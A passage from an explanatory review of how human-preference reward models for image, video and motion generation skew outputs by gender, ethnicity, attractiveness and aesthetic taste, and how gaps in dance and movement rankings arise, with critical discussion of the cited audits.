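Cai and colleagues reached a different result on ethnicity. They used the image generator FLUX to make 100 pictures for each combination of activity, ethnicity and gender, then scored the pictures against captions that left out the attribute being tested. They converted the scores into shares, where equal treatment would give each of the seven ethnic groups 14.3%. White people's share was about 10% with HPSv2.0 and about 15% with PickScore.

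The two audits therefore disagree on whether HPS scores favour White people. Cai's pictures show people doing things in detailed settings, while many of Abdel Magid's are close-ups of faces. The teams may also have used different versions of HPS. The preference seems to depend on the kind of picture and caption, so a developer would need to test with the kinds of prompts users write.

Cai and colleagues found that HPSv2.0 scored men 0.60 standard deviations above women on average, while CLIP, the model it started from, scored women 0.07 higher. HPSv2.1 and PickScore scored women about 0.10 and 0.12 higher, but neither gap differed significantly from CLIP's.

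### Optimizing away an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues then tested how raising these scores changes pictures. They generated 5,000 pictures with each generator from the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and used ReNO, which adjusts the starting noise, to raise each picture's HPSv2.1 score over 20 steps. A separate network rated the attractiveness of each face from 0 to 1.

The average face from the generator PixArt-α rose from 0.15 to 0.87, and the average face from SDXL-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.69. The HPS scores also rose, even though the faces now contradicted the prompt. In another run with PixArt-α, the faces became more attractive whether the prompt asked for an attractive face, an unattractive one or simply a face. Users could therefore find it hard to get an ordinary-looking character. The researchers also cite studies that link seeing idealised faces with body dissatisfaction.

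The attractiveness network agreed with CelebA's labels only 81% of the time, but the change for PixArt-α is too large for such errors to explain, and it is plainly visible in the published examples.

In that second run of 300 pictures, a classifier's label changed from male to female for 61 faces and from female to male for three. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face as White both before and after, so this run cannot show whether ethnicity would change.

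Results from ReNO may not carry over to a generator whose weights have changed through training, so Mannering and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small generator of celebrity faces with PickScore. In both, average attractiveness rose over three rounds of training. The researchers compared 1,000 pictures that the small generator made from the same seeds before and after training. Many faces had become younger and more feminine, and the classifier often labelled a face as White when it had not done so before.

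### Sexualized women

Abdel Magid and colleagues applied ReNO to three fast generators, with 100 rounds of adjustment for each picture. To look for sexualization, they wrote prompts such as "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike", combining two genders, six ethnicities and 35 everyday situations. None of the prompts asked for anything sexual. A classifier sorted each picture into four levels, and the researchers counted every level above neutral as "not safe for work". They also measured the share of the visible person that consisted of bare skin on the body:

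$$\mathrm{skin} = \frac{A_{\mathrm{body}}}{A_{\mathrm{body}} + A_{\mathrm{face}} + A_{\mathrm{clothes}} + A_{\mathrm{hair}}}$$

Each $A$ is an area in pixels. If a figure has 2,000 pixels of body skin, 1,000 of face, 6,000 of clothing and 1,000 of hair, the share is 20%.

PickScore had the largest effect. Raising its score increased the proportion of flagged pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. Bare skin increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men. In the published examples, clothes disappear and poses become sexual during optimization. ImageReward and the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor showed a similar gap between women and men in flagged pictures with one of the three generators, SD-Turbo.

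The researchers acknowledge that the classifier may flag women's bodies more readily than men's. The skin measure avoids that problem and gives a result in the same direction, although a person on a beach can show a lot of skin without being sexualized.

PickScore's training data, Pick-a-Pic, is a likely source of the effect. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, found child sexual abuse material in the dataset, even though its developers had banned users who generated sexual content. *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback* (2025) confirms that the second release contains prompts for adult content. Its researchers took the prompts for their own user study from HPD v2 to protect participants, but still trained on Pick-a-Pic to compare their method fairly with earlier ones. *Smoothed Preference Optimization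 via ReNoise Inversion for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that, as a related side effect, models trained on Pick-a-Pic may generate "overly feminized" people from neutral prompts.

### Changes of ethnicity

Testing for changes of ethnicity is harder, because generators given a neutral prompt such as "photo of a doctor" rarely draw a varied set of people. Abdel Magid and colleagues therefore searched for starting noise that would produce a particular kind of person:

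1. FLUX made three reference pictures for each combination of four ethnicities, two genders and 15 occupations, such as an Asian female doctor.
2. A program adjusted the noise for 200 rounds until the prompt "photo of a female doctor" gave a picture similar to the references.
3. It continued for another 200 rounds with the prompt "photo of a doctor".
4. ReNO then adjusted the noise further to raise a reward model's score for the same neutral prompt.
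5. CLIP compared the pictures from before and after step 4 with averages of real portraits, grouped by the ethnicity and gender that the people in them had reported. Each picture received the label of the closest group.

When ReNO raised the HPS score, 89.2% of the pictures first labelled as non-White ended up labelled as White, compared with 76.1% for ImageReward and 36.2% for CLIP. Pictures first labelled as White almost always kept that label. Raising the ImageReward score also changed the label from female to male in more than 39% of cases, and raising the CLIP score did so in more than 26%. Mannering and colleagues found the opposite change, towards female faces, with HPSv2.1, so the direction depends on the reward model and the prompt.

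The unusual starting noise may partly explain these results. The search had forced it to give a result that the generator seldom produces from a neutral prompt, so almost any further change might have restored the generator's usual output. But two findings suggest that this is not the whole explanation: the rates differ greatly between reward models used with the same generators, and non-White people mostly stayed non-White when the researchers had ReNO lower the score instead of raising it. The percentages apply to this artificial set-up, and the rate in everyday use could be much lower.

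The ethnicity labels are also uncertain, because a generated person has no ethnicity to report and CLIP can measure only resemblance. Abdel Magid and colleagues tried using skin tone instead but found that it depended too much on the lighting.

### From rankings to videos

Cai and colleagues trained a fast version of the video generator VideoCrafter2 with each of three reward models for 200 steps. The prompts described 42 activities, such as baking, running and sleeping. To measure gender bias, they named an ethnicity but not a gender, as in "an East Asian person". To measure ethnicity bias, they wrote only "a person". They made ten videos for each prompt, and three vision-language models labelled 16 frames from each video.

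The table also includes two reward models the team trained on artificial preferences. The second column shows how much higher each reward model scored men than women, in standard deviations. The last two columns show the published bias scores converted into shares of the videos.

| Reward model used in training | Score for men minus score for women | Videos showing men | Videos showing White people |
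|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90% | 89% |
| HPSv2.0 | 0.60 | 96% | 87% |
| HPSv2.1 | −0.10 | 61% | 93% |
| PickScore | −0.12 | 69% | 88% |
| Trained to prefer men | 1.53 | 98% | – |
| Trained to prefer women | −0.74 | 65% | – |

The findings for HPSv2.0 are consistent. Rankers in its training dataset chose men somewhat more often, the reward model scored men higher, and the trained generator showed even more men. The results for HPSv2.1 and PickScore are harder to explain. Both scored women only slightly higher than men, and hardly differently from CLIP, yet the share of men fell by 29 and 21 percentage points. As in the earlier example of the waving figures, training can turn a small difference in score into a large change in output. The direction of the change is also unreliable. T2V-Turbo, an existing generator also based on VideoCrafter2, was trained with HPSv2.1 and two models that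 compare video with text, and its share of men rose from 88% to 92%. A reward model's average preference on still images is therefore a poor predictor of what a video generator will produce.

Training hardly changed the ethnicity of the people shown. Cai and colleagues report that HPSv2.0 and HPSv2.1 reduced the overrepresentation of White people, but the reduction comes from how they calculated it. They subtract an equal share from each group's actual share, and their published figures add up only if the equal share is based on the groups that appeared. Four groups appeared before training, so the equal share was 25%, but only White and Middle Eastern people appeared afterwards, so it rose to 50%. After training with HPSv2.0, the overrepresentation score for White people therefore fell from 0.64 to 0.37, although their actual share fell only from 89% to 87%.

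Differences of a few points in the last column may also be due to labelling errors. When three people checked 400 videos, the majority agreed with the automatic label 99% of the time for gender but only 83% for ethnicity. The large changes in gender are therefore much more reliable.

Training also made the people in the videos more consistent from frame to frame. All 16 frames received the same gender label in 88.5% of videos before training and in 98.3% after training with HPSv2.0. Viewers normally welcome this consistency, but it also means that a stereotyped video has fewer visible glitches to make them doubt it.

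### Attempts to correct the bias

Mannering and colleagues tried to remove the effect of attractiveness from finished reward models. They adjust the original score $S$ using the predicted attractiveness $A$ of the face:

$$\hat{S} = S + aA + b$$

If $a$ is −2, for example, a face with an attractiveness of 0.9 loses 1.8 points and one with 0.4 loses 0.8. The program chooses $a$ and $b$ to minimise

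$$L = \lVert S - \hat{S} \rVert^2 + \lambda\, I(A; \hat{S})$$

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when knowing one reveals nothing about the other. The weight $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The researchers tested this adjustment on 50,000 pictures from five generators, scored by the four reward models with the strongest bias. For each generator, they used 1,000 pictures to find $a$ and $b$ and the other 9,000 to test the result. The correlation between attractiveness and score ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before the adjustment and from −0.01 to 0.11 afterwards.

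The adjustment takes little computation, but it depends on the attractiveness network and carries over that network's biases. If a generator draws attractive faces with fewer faults, the adjustment also removes points that those pictures earned for quality. The researchers tested it on finished pictures, not as a training signal. A developer would probably have to recalculate $a$ and $b$ during training, because the generator changes. The score should still depend on attractiveness when the prompt specifies it.

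Preventing the bias during collection would be better than adjusting for it afterwards, and Mannering and colleagues consider their result on wording more durable than the adjustment. They suggest asking about fidelity and having rankers judge several qualities separately. ImageReward's rankers judged qualities separately before ranking, which may have made them look more carefully.

Cai and colleagues tried to reverse the gender bias with new preference data. They built 2.94 million pairs of FLUX pictures, with a man in one picture and a woman of the same ethnicity doing the same thing in the other. They always marked the picture of the woman as preferred in one version of the data and the picture of the man in the other, without having people rank them. Both versions also included 537,660 pairs from HPD v2 that showed no faces.

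Training the video generator with the woman-preferring reward model lowered the share of men from 90% to 65%. Men were still the majority, even though every artificial label had favoured women. HPSv2.1 had lowered the share slightly further without such labels. The researchers suggest that mixing the two kinds of pairs in the right proportion could produce a balanced generator, but they did not test this.

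They chose one-sided data because a neutral reward model would leave the existing imbalance in place. The formula for the best generator under a KL penalty supports this. If men and women have the same score, their proportions stay as they are in the reference model. To turn 90% men into an even split, women would need a score advantage $\Delta$ with

$$0.1\,e^{\Delta/\beta} = 0.9, \qquad \Delta = \beta \ln 9 \approx 2.2\,\beta$$

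The same advantage would overcorrect a generator that started with 60% men, making it show women 86% of the time. One set of rebalanced rankings therefore cannot suit every generator. Someone also has to decide what the right proportions are. Cai and colleagues advise consulting the people affected, and warn that the technique could be used to exclude a group on purpose.

### Rankers or generators?

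Generators are biased before any preference training. The video generator in Cai's experiment initially produced 90% men, although men appeared in only about 45% of the relevant videos in WebVid-10M, a dataset used to train video generators. The researchers suspect that the bias came from the image generator on which the video generator was built. Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues found similar biases in Stable Diffusion 2.1. When they asked for a person jogging, about 60% of the pictures showed a woman, but when they asked for a person running, about 80% showed a man. Generators can also produce sexualized pictures without a reward model. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), people rated about 22% of generated pictures as sexualized or containing nudity, although one of the two generators was trained only on images marked as safe for work.

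Human taste can also shape a generator before anyone ranks its output. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) examines the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, a model that scores pictures for beauty. Its developers trained it on ratings mainly from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts, and Stability AI trained early versions of Stable Diffusion on pictures selected using its scores.

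Among about 1.2 billion pictures, those with captions that mention women were more likely than average to score at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality, while those with captions that mention men or LGBTQ+ people were less likely. Among the high-scoring pictures, 15,706 captions contained "woman" or "women", 102 contained "gay" or "gays", and none contained "non-binary". A generator with no preference training may therefore still reflect the taste of a small group of raters.

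A reward model could learn to give attractive faces higher scores even if no ranker was biased. If generators draw attractive young faces with fewer errors, perhaps because the training data contains more of them, a ranker who cares only about quality will choose those faces more often. Mannering's test with real photographs makes this unlikely to be the full explanation for the preference for attractive faces. The audits contain no equivalent test of rankers for gender and ethnicity.

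None of the three audits ran a direct experiment, in which two groups would rank the same images, one by fidelity and one by aesthetic preference. Researchers would train a reward model on each group's rankings and use each model to train a separate copy of the same generator. Since everything else would be the same, any difference between the two generators' output would come from the rankings.

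## Movements that the rankings do not cover

Biases about looks distort people's comparisons, and rankings can also contain little or nothing about some kinds of movement, body or taste. Most published movement rankings cover clips of one standard figure doing everyday actions or exercises for a few seconds. Researchers also drop many pairs before training, including those in which both clips fail.

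### Clips too short for a dance phrase

MotionPercept's clips last only 2.5 seconds, which is long enough for a ranker to spot a sliding foot but too short to see how a dance phrase develops. At 120 beats per minute, a clip covers five beats, but dancers usually count in eights. For an experiment on choreography, Darda and Cross (2022, *The computer, A choreographer?*) recorded eight-step sequences from Bharatanatyam, a classical Indian dance, that lasted about 9.5 seconds each. A MotionPercept clip would hold roughly two of those steps.

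HY-Motion's clips can last 12 seconds, which is enough for a phrase but not a whole dance. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that makes dance videos from music in *MACE-Dance*. They write that a complete piece lasts 30 seconds to four minutes and that short clips "fail to capture the choreographic structure". Yet the people who judged their system watched eight-second clips. The evaluation in *MEGADance* (2025), which describes an earlier dance generator, used 34-second clips.

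The clips are probably short partly to limit viewing time. If they lasted 34 seconds instead of 2.5, people could answer only about a fourteenth as many questions in the same viewing time.

### One body, without fingers or a face

MotionPercept's format does not store body shape, so the same figure performs every clip. In *HY-Motion 1.0*, Tencent's team explains that it transferred all its recordings to one neutral skeleton without hands. A heavy dancer and a slight one doing the same steps would look much alike.

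Some dances convey much of their meaning through details that a bare skeleton leaves out. Bharatanatyam dancers tell stories with a vocabulary of hand gestures and eye movements. Folklórico, a family of regional Mexican dances, depends partly on how the dancer moves a wide skirt. A ranker looking at a skeleton could judge the footwork and posture of either dance, but not the gestures or the skirt.

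Recordings of dance have some of the same gaps. In *InfiniteDance*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared 13 earlier collections of 3D dance and found that none included facial expressions and only five included finger movements.

Automatic cleaning can remove unusual movement before rankers see it. Tencent's filters took out "abnormal poses", joints with outlying speeds and clips with almost no movement. These filters are a sensible way to catch tracking errors, but they could also remove a contortionist's backbend or a long-held pose. The HY-Motion report does not say how much genuine movement they removed. Yang and colleagues also discarded nearly still clips from their online videos, as well as clips showing more than one person, which excludes partner dances. They acknowledge that their data may be biased in dance style, body shape and culture.

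### Which actions and dances are included

MotionCritic's training data included everyday actions and aerobic exercises but no dance. Jia and colleagues nevertheless used its score to check generated dances in *Skeleton2Stage*. The score can reasonably detect a broken movement in a dance, but its training did not cover rhythm or style.

InstructMotion's prompts are more varied, but they imitate MotionGPT's training data, so most describe familiar movements. Unlike the other preference datasets, EchoAvatar includes human comparisons of generated dances, but the raters looked for the best and the least plausible movement rather than good choreography.

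HY-Motion's training data has more than 200 classes of movement in six groups: locomotion, sports, fitness and outdoor activities, daily activities, social interactions and leisure, and game character actions. Dance is not one of the six groups, though it may be a class within one of them. The report describes the prompts behind its preference pairs as diverse but doesn't break them down by type. In the final test, people rated the model 3.76 out of 5 for following prompts about locomotion, but only 3.01 to 3.25 for the other five groups. Preference training therefore has more room to improve the model's results on those five groups, if the rankings cover them.

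Much broader dance recordings now exist. The InfiniteDance dataset has about 101 hours of movement, compared with about 78 hours in the 13 earlier collections combined. Li and colleagues estimated the movements, including those of fingers and faces, from online videos of more than 1,000 dancers in 30 genres. A generator can learn to imitate these recordings, but they contain no human comparisons of good and bad attempts.

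### What dropped pairs remove

Preference training needs a winner in each pair, so it can learn nothing from a pair in which both clips fail.

A simple model shows which prompts this affects most. Suppose each clip for a prompt succeeds with probability $q$, independently of the others. The chance that exactly one of two clips succeeds is

$$2q(1-q)$$

The last column of the table gives the chance that a set of eight clips contains at least one success and one failure.

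| Chance that a clip succeeds | Both of two fail | Exactly one succeeds | Both succeed | Success and failure among eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 10% | 0.3% | 34% |
| 20% | 64% | 32% | 4% | 83% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 99% |
| 80% | 4% | 32% | 64% | 83% |
| 95% | 0.3% | 10% | 90% | 34% |

Prompts that the generator gets right half the time produce a clear winner most often. Prompts that it gets right 5% or 95% of the time produce one about a fifth as often, though at 95% the generator has little left to learn.

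InstructMotion's rankers skipped 37% of its pairs for this reason. If every prompt were equally hard, a success rate of 39% per clip would produce this total, and all prompts would lose pairs at the same rate. The total would also be 37% if MotionGPT could never perform 37% of the prompts and always produced at least one acceptable clip for the rest, but then more than a third of the prompts would contribute nothing. Knowing which actions the skipped prompts described would help distinguish these cases.

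Even less is known about the HY-Motion pairs. Tencent's team dropped 77% of them because they had no clear winner. In the simple model, the remaining 23% would be pairs with one success and one failure, which is the share expected if the generator succeeds either 13% or 87% of the time. Nearly all the dropped pairs would be double failures at the lower rate and double successes at the higher one. Real judgments also include near-ties, which are not part of the model. The report does not give the number of dropped pairs of each kind or the groups of movement they came from.

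Dropping two good clips does little harm if the aim is to remove errors. For dance, it may discard useful information, because two correct performances can differ in mood or phrasing, and rankers may disagree about which they prefer.

### Dancers and other viewers

InstructMotion's six rankers studied computer science. Dancers do judge generated dance, but usually to test a finished system. Yang and colleagues showed videos from five systems to 40 people with dance backgrounds, who picked the best for each of 30 pieces of music. They judged six qualities, including timing, physical plausibility and creativity. MEGADance's 30 judges also had dance backgrounds, and neither study used the judges' answers for training.

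Rankings by dancers would be practical to collect on this scale. If all 40 people judged every piece of music, they made 1,200 comparisons of five videos for each quality. Each comparison gives at least four preference pairs unless the judge picks all five videos, so the total could be around 4,800 pairs. That is about twice the number of usable choices in InstructMotion. But 30 pieces of music are few to train on, and the pairs from one comparison are not independent.

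Whether dancers' rankings would differ much from other people's depends on the question they are asked. The clearest evidence comes from Tai Chi. In *Is Beauty in the Eyes of the Beholder?*, Zamparo, Zorzi and colleagues (2015) showed clips of about a minute to 26 practitioners and 30 sports science students who knew nothing about martial arts. Ten of the performers had trained for 15 years on average, and the other 15 for 2.4 years. The viewers rated technique and beauty from 0 to 10.

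Both practitioners and students clearly preferred the experienced performers. For technique, practitioners gave the experienced performers an average of 5.2 and the less experienced ones 3.3, while students gave them 6.4 and 4.0. The practitioners were stricter, but this would not matter in a ranking, where only the order counts. Practitioners also scored technique and beauty differently, though only by about 0.3 points on the ten-point scale, while students gave almost the same score for both. Untrained rankers may therefore be good enough to separate skilled movement from mediocre movement, but less useful for identifying what is wrong with a technique.

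Raters may need more training to judge timing. *Aligning Human Motion Generation with Human Perceptions* did not test this because its clips had no music. For *Rhythm is a Dancer* (2021), 45 people, seven of them professional dancers, rated how well salsa clips matched the music. The non-professionals struggled to tell synchronized from unsynchronized movement. Seven professionals are too few to measure the difference precisely, but the result is a reason to be careful about who judges whether a dancer is on the beat.

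Familiarity with a dance can also affect how people rank it. Darda and Cross (2022), in *The role of expertise and culture in visual art appreciation*, asked 90 Indian and Western participants to rate clips of ballet and Bharatanatyam. Dancers liked all the clips more than non-dancers did, which would not change a ranking. But Western non-dancers rated ballet as more beautiful than Bharatanatyam, and no other group showed such a preference for its own culture's dance. If the prompt is just "a person dances", rankings from Western non-dancers could gradually push a generator towards ballet.

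Experts have biases too. In Darda and Cross's choreography experiment, a dancer performed sequences of Bharatanatyam steps, some composed by a person and others put in random order by a computer. The 44 dance experts showed a bias against the computer's choreography. In another experiment, believing that a computer had made a dance influenced the ratings of both experts and non-experts. This bias matters less for ordinary preference pairs, because the same generator usually makes both clips, but it could distort a comparison between generated dances and recordings if the judges know which is which.

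Standards for good movement also depend on the form. *Evaluations of dyadic synchrony* summarises earlier findings that viewers prefer larger, faster dance movements and longer balances. It also cites evidence that dancers particularly appreciate movements from their own repertoire. In the Tai Chi study, viewers gave higher scores to slow, wide and smooth movements. MotionCritic receives no prompt, so only the movement itself can indicate which standard applies.

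These experiments are hard to combine because, according to *Toward a neuroaesthetics of interactions*, researchers disagree about who counts as an expert and whether to measure beauty, enjoyment or interest. None of the experiments involved training a generator. A direct test would have dancers and non-dancers rank the same clips, train a separate copy of a generator on each group's answers, and ask both groups to judge the results.

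### Nine dances that generators could not perform

In late 2025, the news site The Markup tested how well commercial video generators could depict particular dances (*How we tested and evaluated AI-generated dance videos*, 2026). Reporters gave nine prompts to each of four generators: OpenAI's Sora 2, Google's Veo 3.1, Kuaishou's Kling 2.5 and MiniMax's Hailuo 2.3. The dances included the Macarena, the chicken dance, two TikTok dances, a Jalisco folklórico dance and the bird dance of the Cahuilla, a Native American people in Southern California.

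Of the 36 videos, 35 showed someone dancing, but none showed the dance requested. Eleven had visible faults, such as a head turning separately from its body. Describing the steps in detail did not make the dances more accurate, so unfamiliar dance names were probably not the generators' only problem.

One Veo video was meant to show an exercise from the Horton technique, a form of modern dance. Choreographer Emma Andre called it "staggeringly lifelike", although it did not contain the movement in the prompt. A ranker who did not know the exercise could easily prefer such a video. The Markup's *Generative AI is eating culture* (2026) reports that folklórico teacher Nadia Arambula found the videos lacked the proper footwork, posture and skirt movement. She also had to stop and look for some of the visual faults, and might have missed them while scrolling through social media.

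The test shows a gap in the generators but not that human rankings caused it, because The Markup did not examine how the companies had trained their models. A lack of labelled videos of these dances could produce the same gap without any preference training. Measuring the effect of rankings would require testing the same generator on the same dances before and after preference training.

The sample is also small, because reporters submitted each prompt only once per generator. If all 36 attempts had the same independent chance of success, that chance could still be as high as 8%. One reviewer marked most of the videos, and dancers checked the cultural dances. Later versions of the generators may do better, and The Markup did not test models built specifically for human movement.

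The result shows why ordinary rankings would be an inefficient way to fix the problem. With a success rate of 8%, only about 15% of pairs would contain one correct dance and one incorrect one. In nearly all the others, rankers would be choosing between two incorrect dances, and the generator would be rewarded for whichever looked better.

### Ways to fill the gaps

MotionCritic was almost as accurate on clips from FLAME, a generator absent from its training data, which is the best argument that rankings need not cover every kind of movement. Many faults, such as jitter and distorted limbs, look wrong in any movement, so a model can plausibly recognise them in actions it was not trained on. But the FLAME clips were 2.5 seconds long, like the training clips, and used a similar figure. The test did not measure accuracy on choreography, hands or timing to music.

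Wider prompt sets would help where a generator already has some ability. A developer could write prompts for each of InfiniteDance's 30 genres and check how many usable pairs each genre produces. Otherwise, broader training data may be needed first, though adding hours does not improve every kind of movement equally. When Tencent's team added its larger dataset, the rating for following fitness and outdoor prompts rose from 2.73 to 3.02, but the rating for social interactions and leisure hardly changed (3.17 and 3.15).

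Developers can also generate more clips for hard prompts. With eight clips instead of two, a prompt with a 5% success rate has a 34% chance of giving at least one success and one failure, instead of 10%, though the ranker has more to watch. If the generator never succeeds, more clips will not help, and the developer needs a recording of the movement, which can serve as the preferred sample, as in SoPo. Another option is to choose pairs on which several reward models disagree, as Christiano and colleagues did, but models trained on similar data may give similar scores to a movement that none of them can score accurately.

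Sheng and colleagues mention training methods that do not require pairs. Such a method could still use a skipped pair by treating both failed clips as examples of what to avoid, though this would not teach the generator what a correct performance looks like. Researchers could at least publish the dropped prompts with a reason for each, so that others can see which movements are missing.

Dancers would be most useful for ranking timing, technique and style, while other people could continue to look for obvious faults. General dance training would not be enough to judge a bird dance, which would need judges who know bird dancing, and some of them may not want to help. Emily Clarke, a Cahuilla bird dancer, told The Markup that a version without the dance's cultural and social importance is "not bird dancing". Clarke would stop posting videos publicly if it turned out that developers had used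 them for training. Arambula, however, does not object to developers using videos of folklórico performances. Because dancers differ on this, developers who want to cover more dances will have to ask the people who dance them.

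## Unconventional art and differing tastes

Some people ask an image generator for a picture that most rankers would reject, such as a blurred, gloomy street in clashing colours. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that training on average taste overrides such requests. They call a picture "anti-aesthetic" if it departs from conventional beauty because the user wants it to, not because the generator made a mistake. People at first rejected Expressionism and abstract art too, and Dada artists used deliberate ugliness to confront the First World War.

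Guo and colleagues also worry about an effect on users that they call "reversed alignment". If a generator keeps returning a prettier picture than the one requested, this implies that the request was wrong, and users may adapt their taste to the generator's output.

### Asking for ugly pictures

The test of generators used 300 captions from COCO, a public collection of captioned photographs, and 12 qualities from the reward model VisionReward, including lighting, colour, detail and emotion. For each caption, a language model wrote a new prompt asking for what VisionReward's rankers were told to mark as bad on two to four of these qualities, chosen at random. Each of ten generators made one picture from the original caption and one from the new prompt. Another model judged which of the two pictures fitted the new prompt better, and its judgments agreed closely with people's (a kappa of 0.80,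 where 1 is perfect agreement).

DanceFlux, a version of FLUX trained with DanceGRPO on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, had the worst result. In about 64% of cases, the picture made from the new prompt matched that prompt no better than the ordinary picture did.

The table shows how far each generator's average HPSv3 score fell when it was prompted for an anti-aesthetic picture. Both pictures were scored against the original caption, so a large drop means the generator followed the prompt.

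| Generator | Training | Ordinary picture | Anti-aesthetic picture | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Dev | Starting point for comparison | 12.2 | 9.1 | 3.2 |
| DanceFlux | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 13.9 | 12.8 | 1.1 |
| PrefFlux | Following complex prompts | 13.0 | 10.2 | 2.8 |
| Flux Krea | One team's own taste | 12.1 | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | Starting point for comparison | 11.7 | 6.5 | 5.2 |
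| The same, GenEval version | Following prompts | 11.5 | 6.6 | 4.9 |
| The same, PickScore version | PickScore | 13.5 | 10.7 | 2.8 |
| SDXL | Starting point for comparison | 8.5 | 4.4 | 4.0 |
| Playground 2.5 | General aesthetics | 11.3 | 7.1 | 4.2 |
| Nano Banana | Closed model | 12.1 | 2.7 | 9.4 |

DanceFlux's attempts at ugly pictures scored higher than FLUX.1 Dev's ordinary ones. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 on PickScore nearly halved the drop in score between its ordinary pictures and its attempts at ugly ones, but did not significantly reduce the number of prompts on which the score fell (p = 0.57), so the generator was still responding to the requests. Nano Banana, Google's closed model, had the largest drop and still made attractive pictures from ordinary captions, so a generator can respond strongly to requests for ugliness without losing the ability to make attractive pictures.

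A test of emotions gave a similar result. The researchers wrote 30 neutral prompts and inserted "happy", "sad", "angry" or "fearful" into each. BLIP, an image-text network not trained on rankings, then scored how well each face showed the emotion. DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces and 0.27 for angry ones, while FLUX.1 Dev scored about 0.5 for both.

### How reward models score unconventional pictures

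Guo and colleagues then gave reward models the anti-aesthetic prompt and both pictures. HPSv3 gave the higher score to the picture that fitted the prompt only 38% of the time. HPSv2.1 did so 57% of the time, ImageReward 76% and PickScore 85%. BLIP reached 97% and CLIP 91%, so the prompts were not too hard for networks of this kind.

However, the published figures imply that the anti-aesthetic picture was the right answer in nearly every pair, so a model that always favoured the worse-looking picture would have scored close to 100%. HPSv3's result is still bad, but the other results do not show how well those models would do if some of the generators had ignored the prompt.

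A test with photographs avoids part of this problem because people made the unconventional pictures. The researchers collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate effects such as blur, grain and odd exposure. For each one, a generator made a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the effect. HPSv3 scored the clean pictures 5.9 points higher on average, even when its prompt asked for the effect. This is a large gap, since HPSv3 scores usually lie between 0 and 15.

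Paintings also scored low. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while attractive generated pictures can reach 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of 12 on HPSv3's leaderboard of generators in August 2025. BLIP matched the same paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their subjects were recognisable.

The painting scores are the paper's most striking result but its weakest evidence. Scores for different prompts are not directly comparable, so comparing Munch's 5.23 with the score of a generated picture of something else means little. A low score also does not show that a generator would fail to produce a painting like Munch's. It matters only if a developer trains on that score and the prompt asks for such a painting. The DanceFlux experiment is much closer to that situation.

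### What filtering for agreement removes

HPSv3 was trained mainly on pairs that its rankers agreed on almost completely, and the rankers had first passed a test of how well they agreed with artists. Guo and colleagues object that this process discards the pairs in which unconventional preferences would appear.

Keeping only the pairs on which most judges agree can hide minority tastes. Suppose 70% of people prefer a conventional picture and 30% an unusual one. Nine people judge the pair, and the developer keeps it only if at least eight agree. The pair has a 20% chance of being kept, and among kept pairs like this one, the unusual picture is the recorded winner only about once in 450 times. With one judge per pair and no filter, it would win 30% of the time. A pair on which 95% of people agree has a 93% chance of being kept. The reward model is therefore trained mostly on pairs that people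 agree about, and the divided pairs that remain look nearly unanimous.

The experiment fits this account but doesn't prove it. PickScore, which learned from single choices by thousands of website users, did far better than HPSv3 on anti-aesthetic prompts. However, the two models also use different networks and were trained on different pictures, and HPSv3's rankers were told not to consider only the match between text and image. Retraining HPSv3 on the unfiltered answers would settle the question.

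Filtering helps because much disagreement is noise. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, had 15 people rate each of about 5,000 generated pictures. Their model predicted which of two pictures a person had rated higher about 66% of the time. When they left out pairs that the person had rated almost equally, accuracy rose to nearly 80%. A filter based on group agreement removes these near-ties, but it also removes firm minority opinions. Asking the same person more than once, or asking how strong each preference is, could separate the two. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Preferences Diverge*, also treat "minority samples" as a difficulty for training and propose a version of DPO that adapts to them.

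Averaging can fail even when every answer is kept. Suppose half of viewers give a bold picture 9 out of 10 and the other half give it 3, while a second picture gets the opposite ratings. Both average 6. A bland third picture that gets 7 from everyone has the highest average, although it is nobody's favourite. Guo and colleagues report that the team behind the generator Flux Krea criticised popular reward models in 2025 for this reason, saying that averaged preferences end up in a "no-body's happy here" zone.

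The Krea team trained its generator, Flux Krea, on its own taste instead. Flux Krea followed anti-aesthetic prompts better than the other three FLUX versions, but it also started from a rawer version of the model, so training on the team's taste may not be the reason. This approach also does little for someone who dislikes the team's taste.

### The LAION predictor and art history

Averaging also affected the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, which helped select training pictures for early versions of Stable Diffusion. Taylor and colleagues used the predictor to score 249,351 pictures from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and 81,444 from WikiArt, an online encyclopedia of mostly Western art.

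In WikiArt, realistic paintings scored highest. More than a third of the landscapes scored at least 6, but none of the 4,968 abstract paintings did. A stricter threshold of 6.5 admitted 208 of 214 works by the Paris street painter Edouard Cortès, but only one of 762 by Picasso and none of 107 by Andy Warhol. A developer who kept only pictures above that threshold would train a generator on many Parisian street scenes but very little Cubism.

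Only 177 of the museum's pictures reached a score of 6.5. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, and none came from the departments of Islamic art, Egyptian art, or the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Taylor and colleagues call this an "imperial gaze". They also acknowledge that the predictor favours flat, figurative pictures, which make up much more of some of the museum's collections than others. The median score was 4.71 for the arts of Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas and 4.72 for European sculpture and decorative arts, so photographs of carved objects seem to score low wherever the objects come from. The comparison between Cortès and Picasso is better evidence of a bias in taste, since both are represented by pictures.

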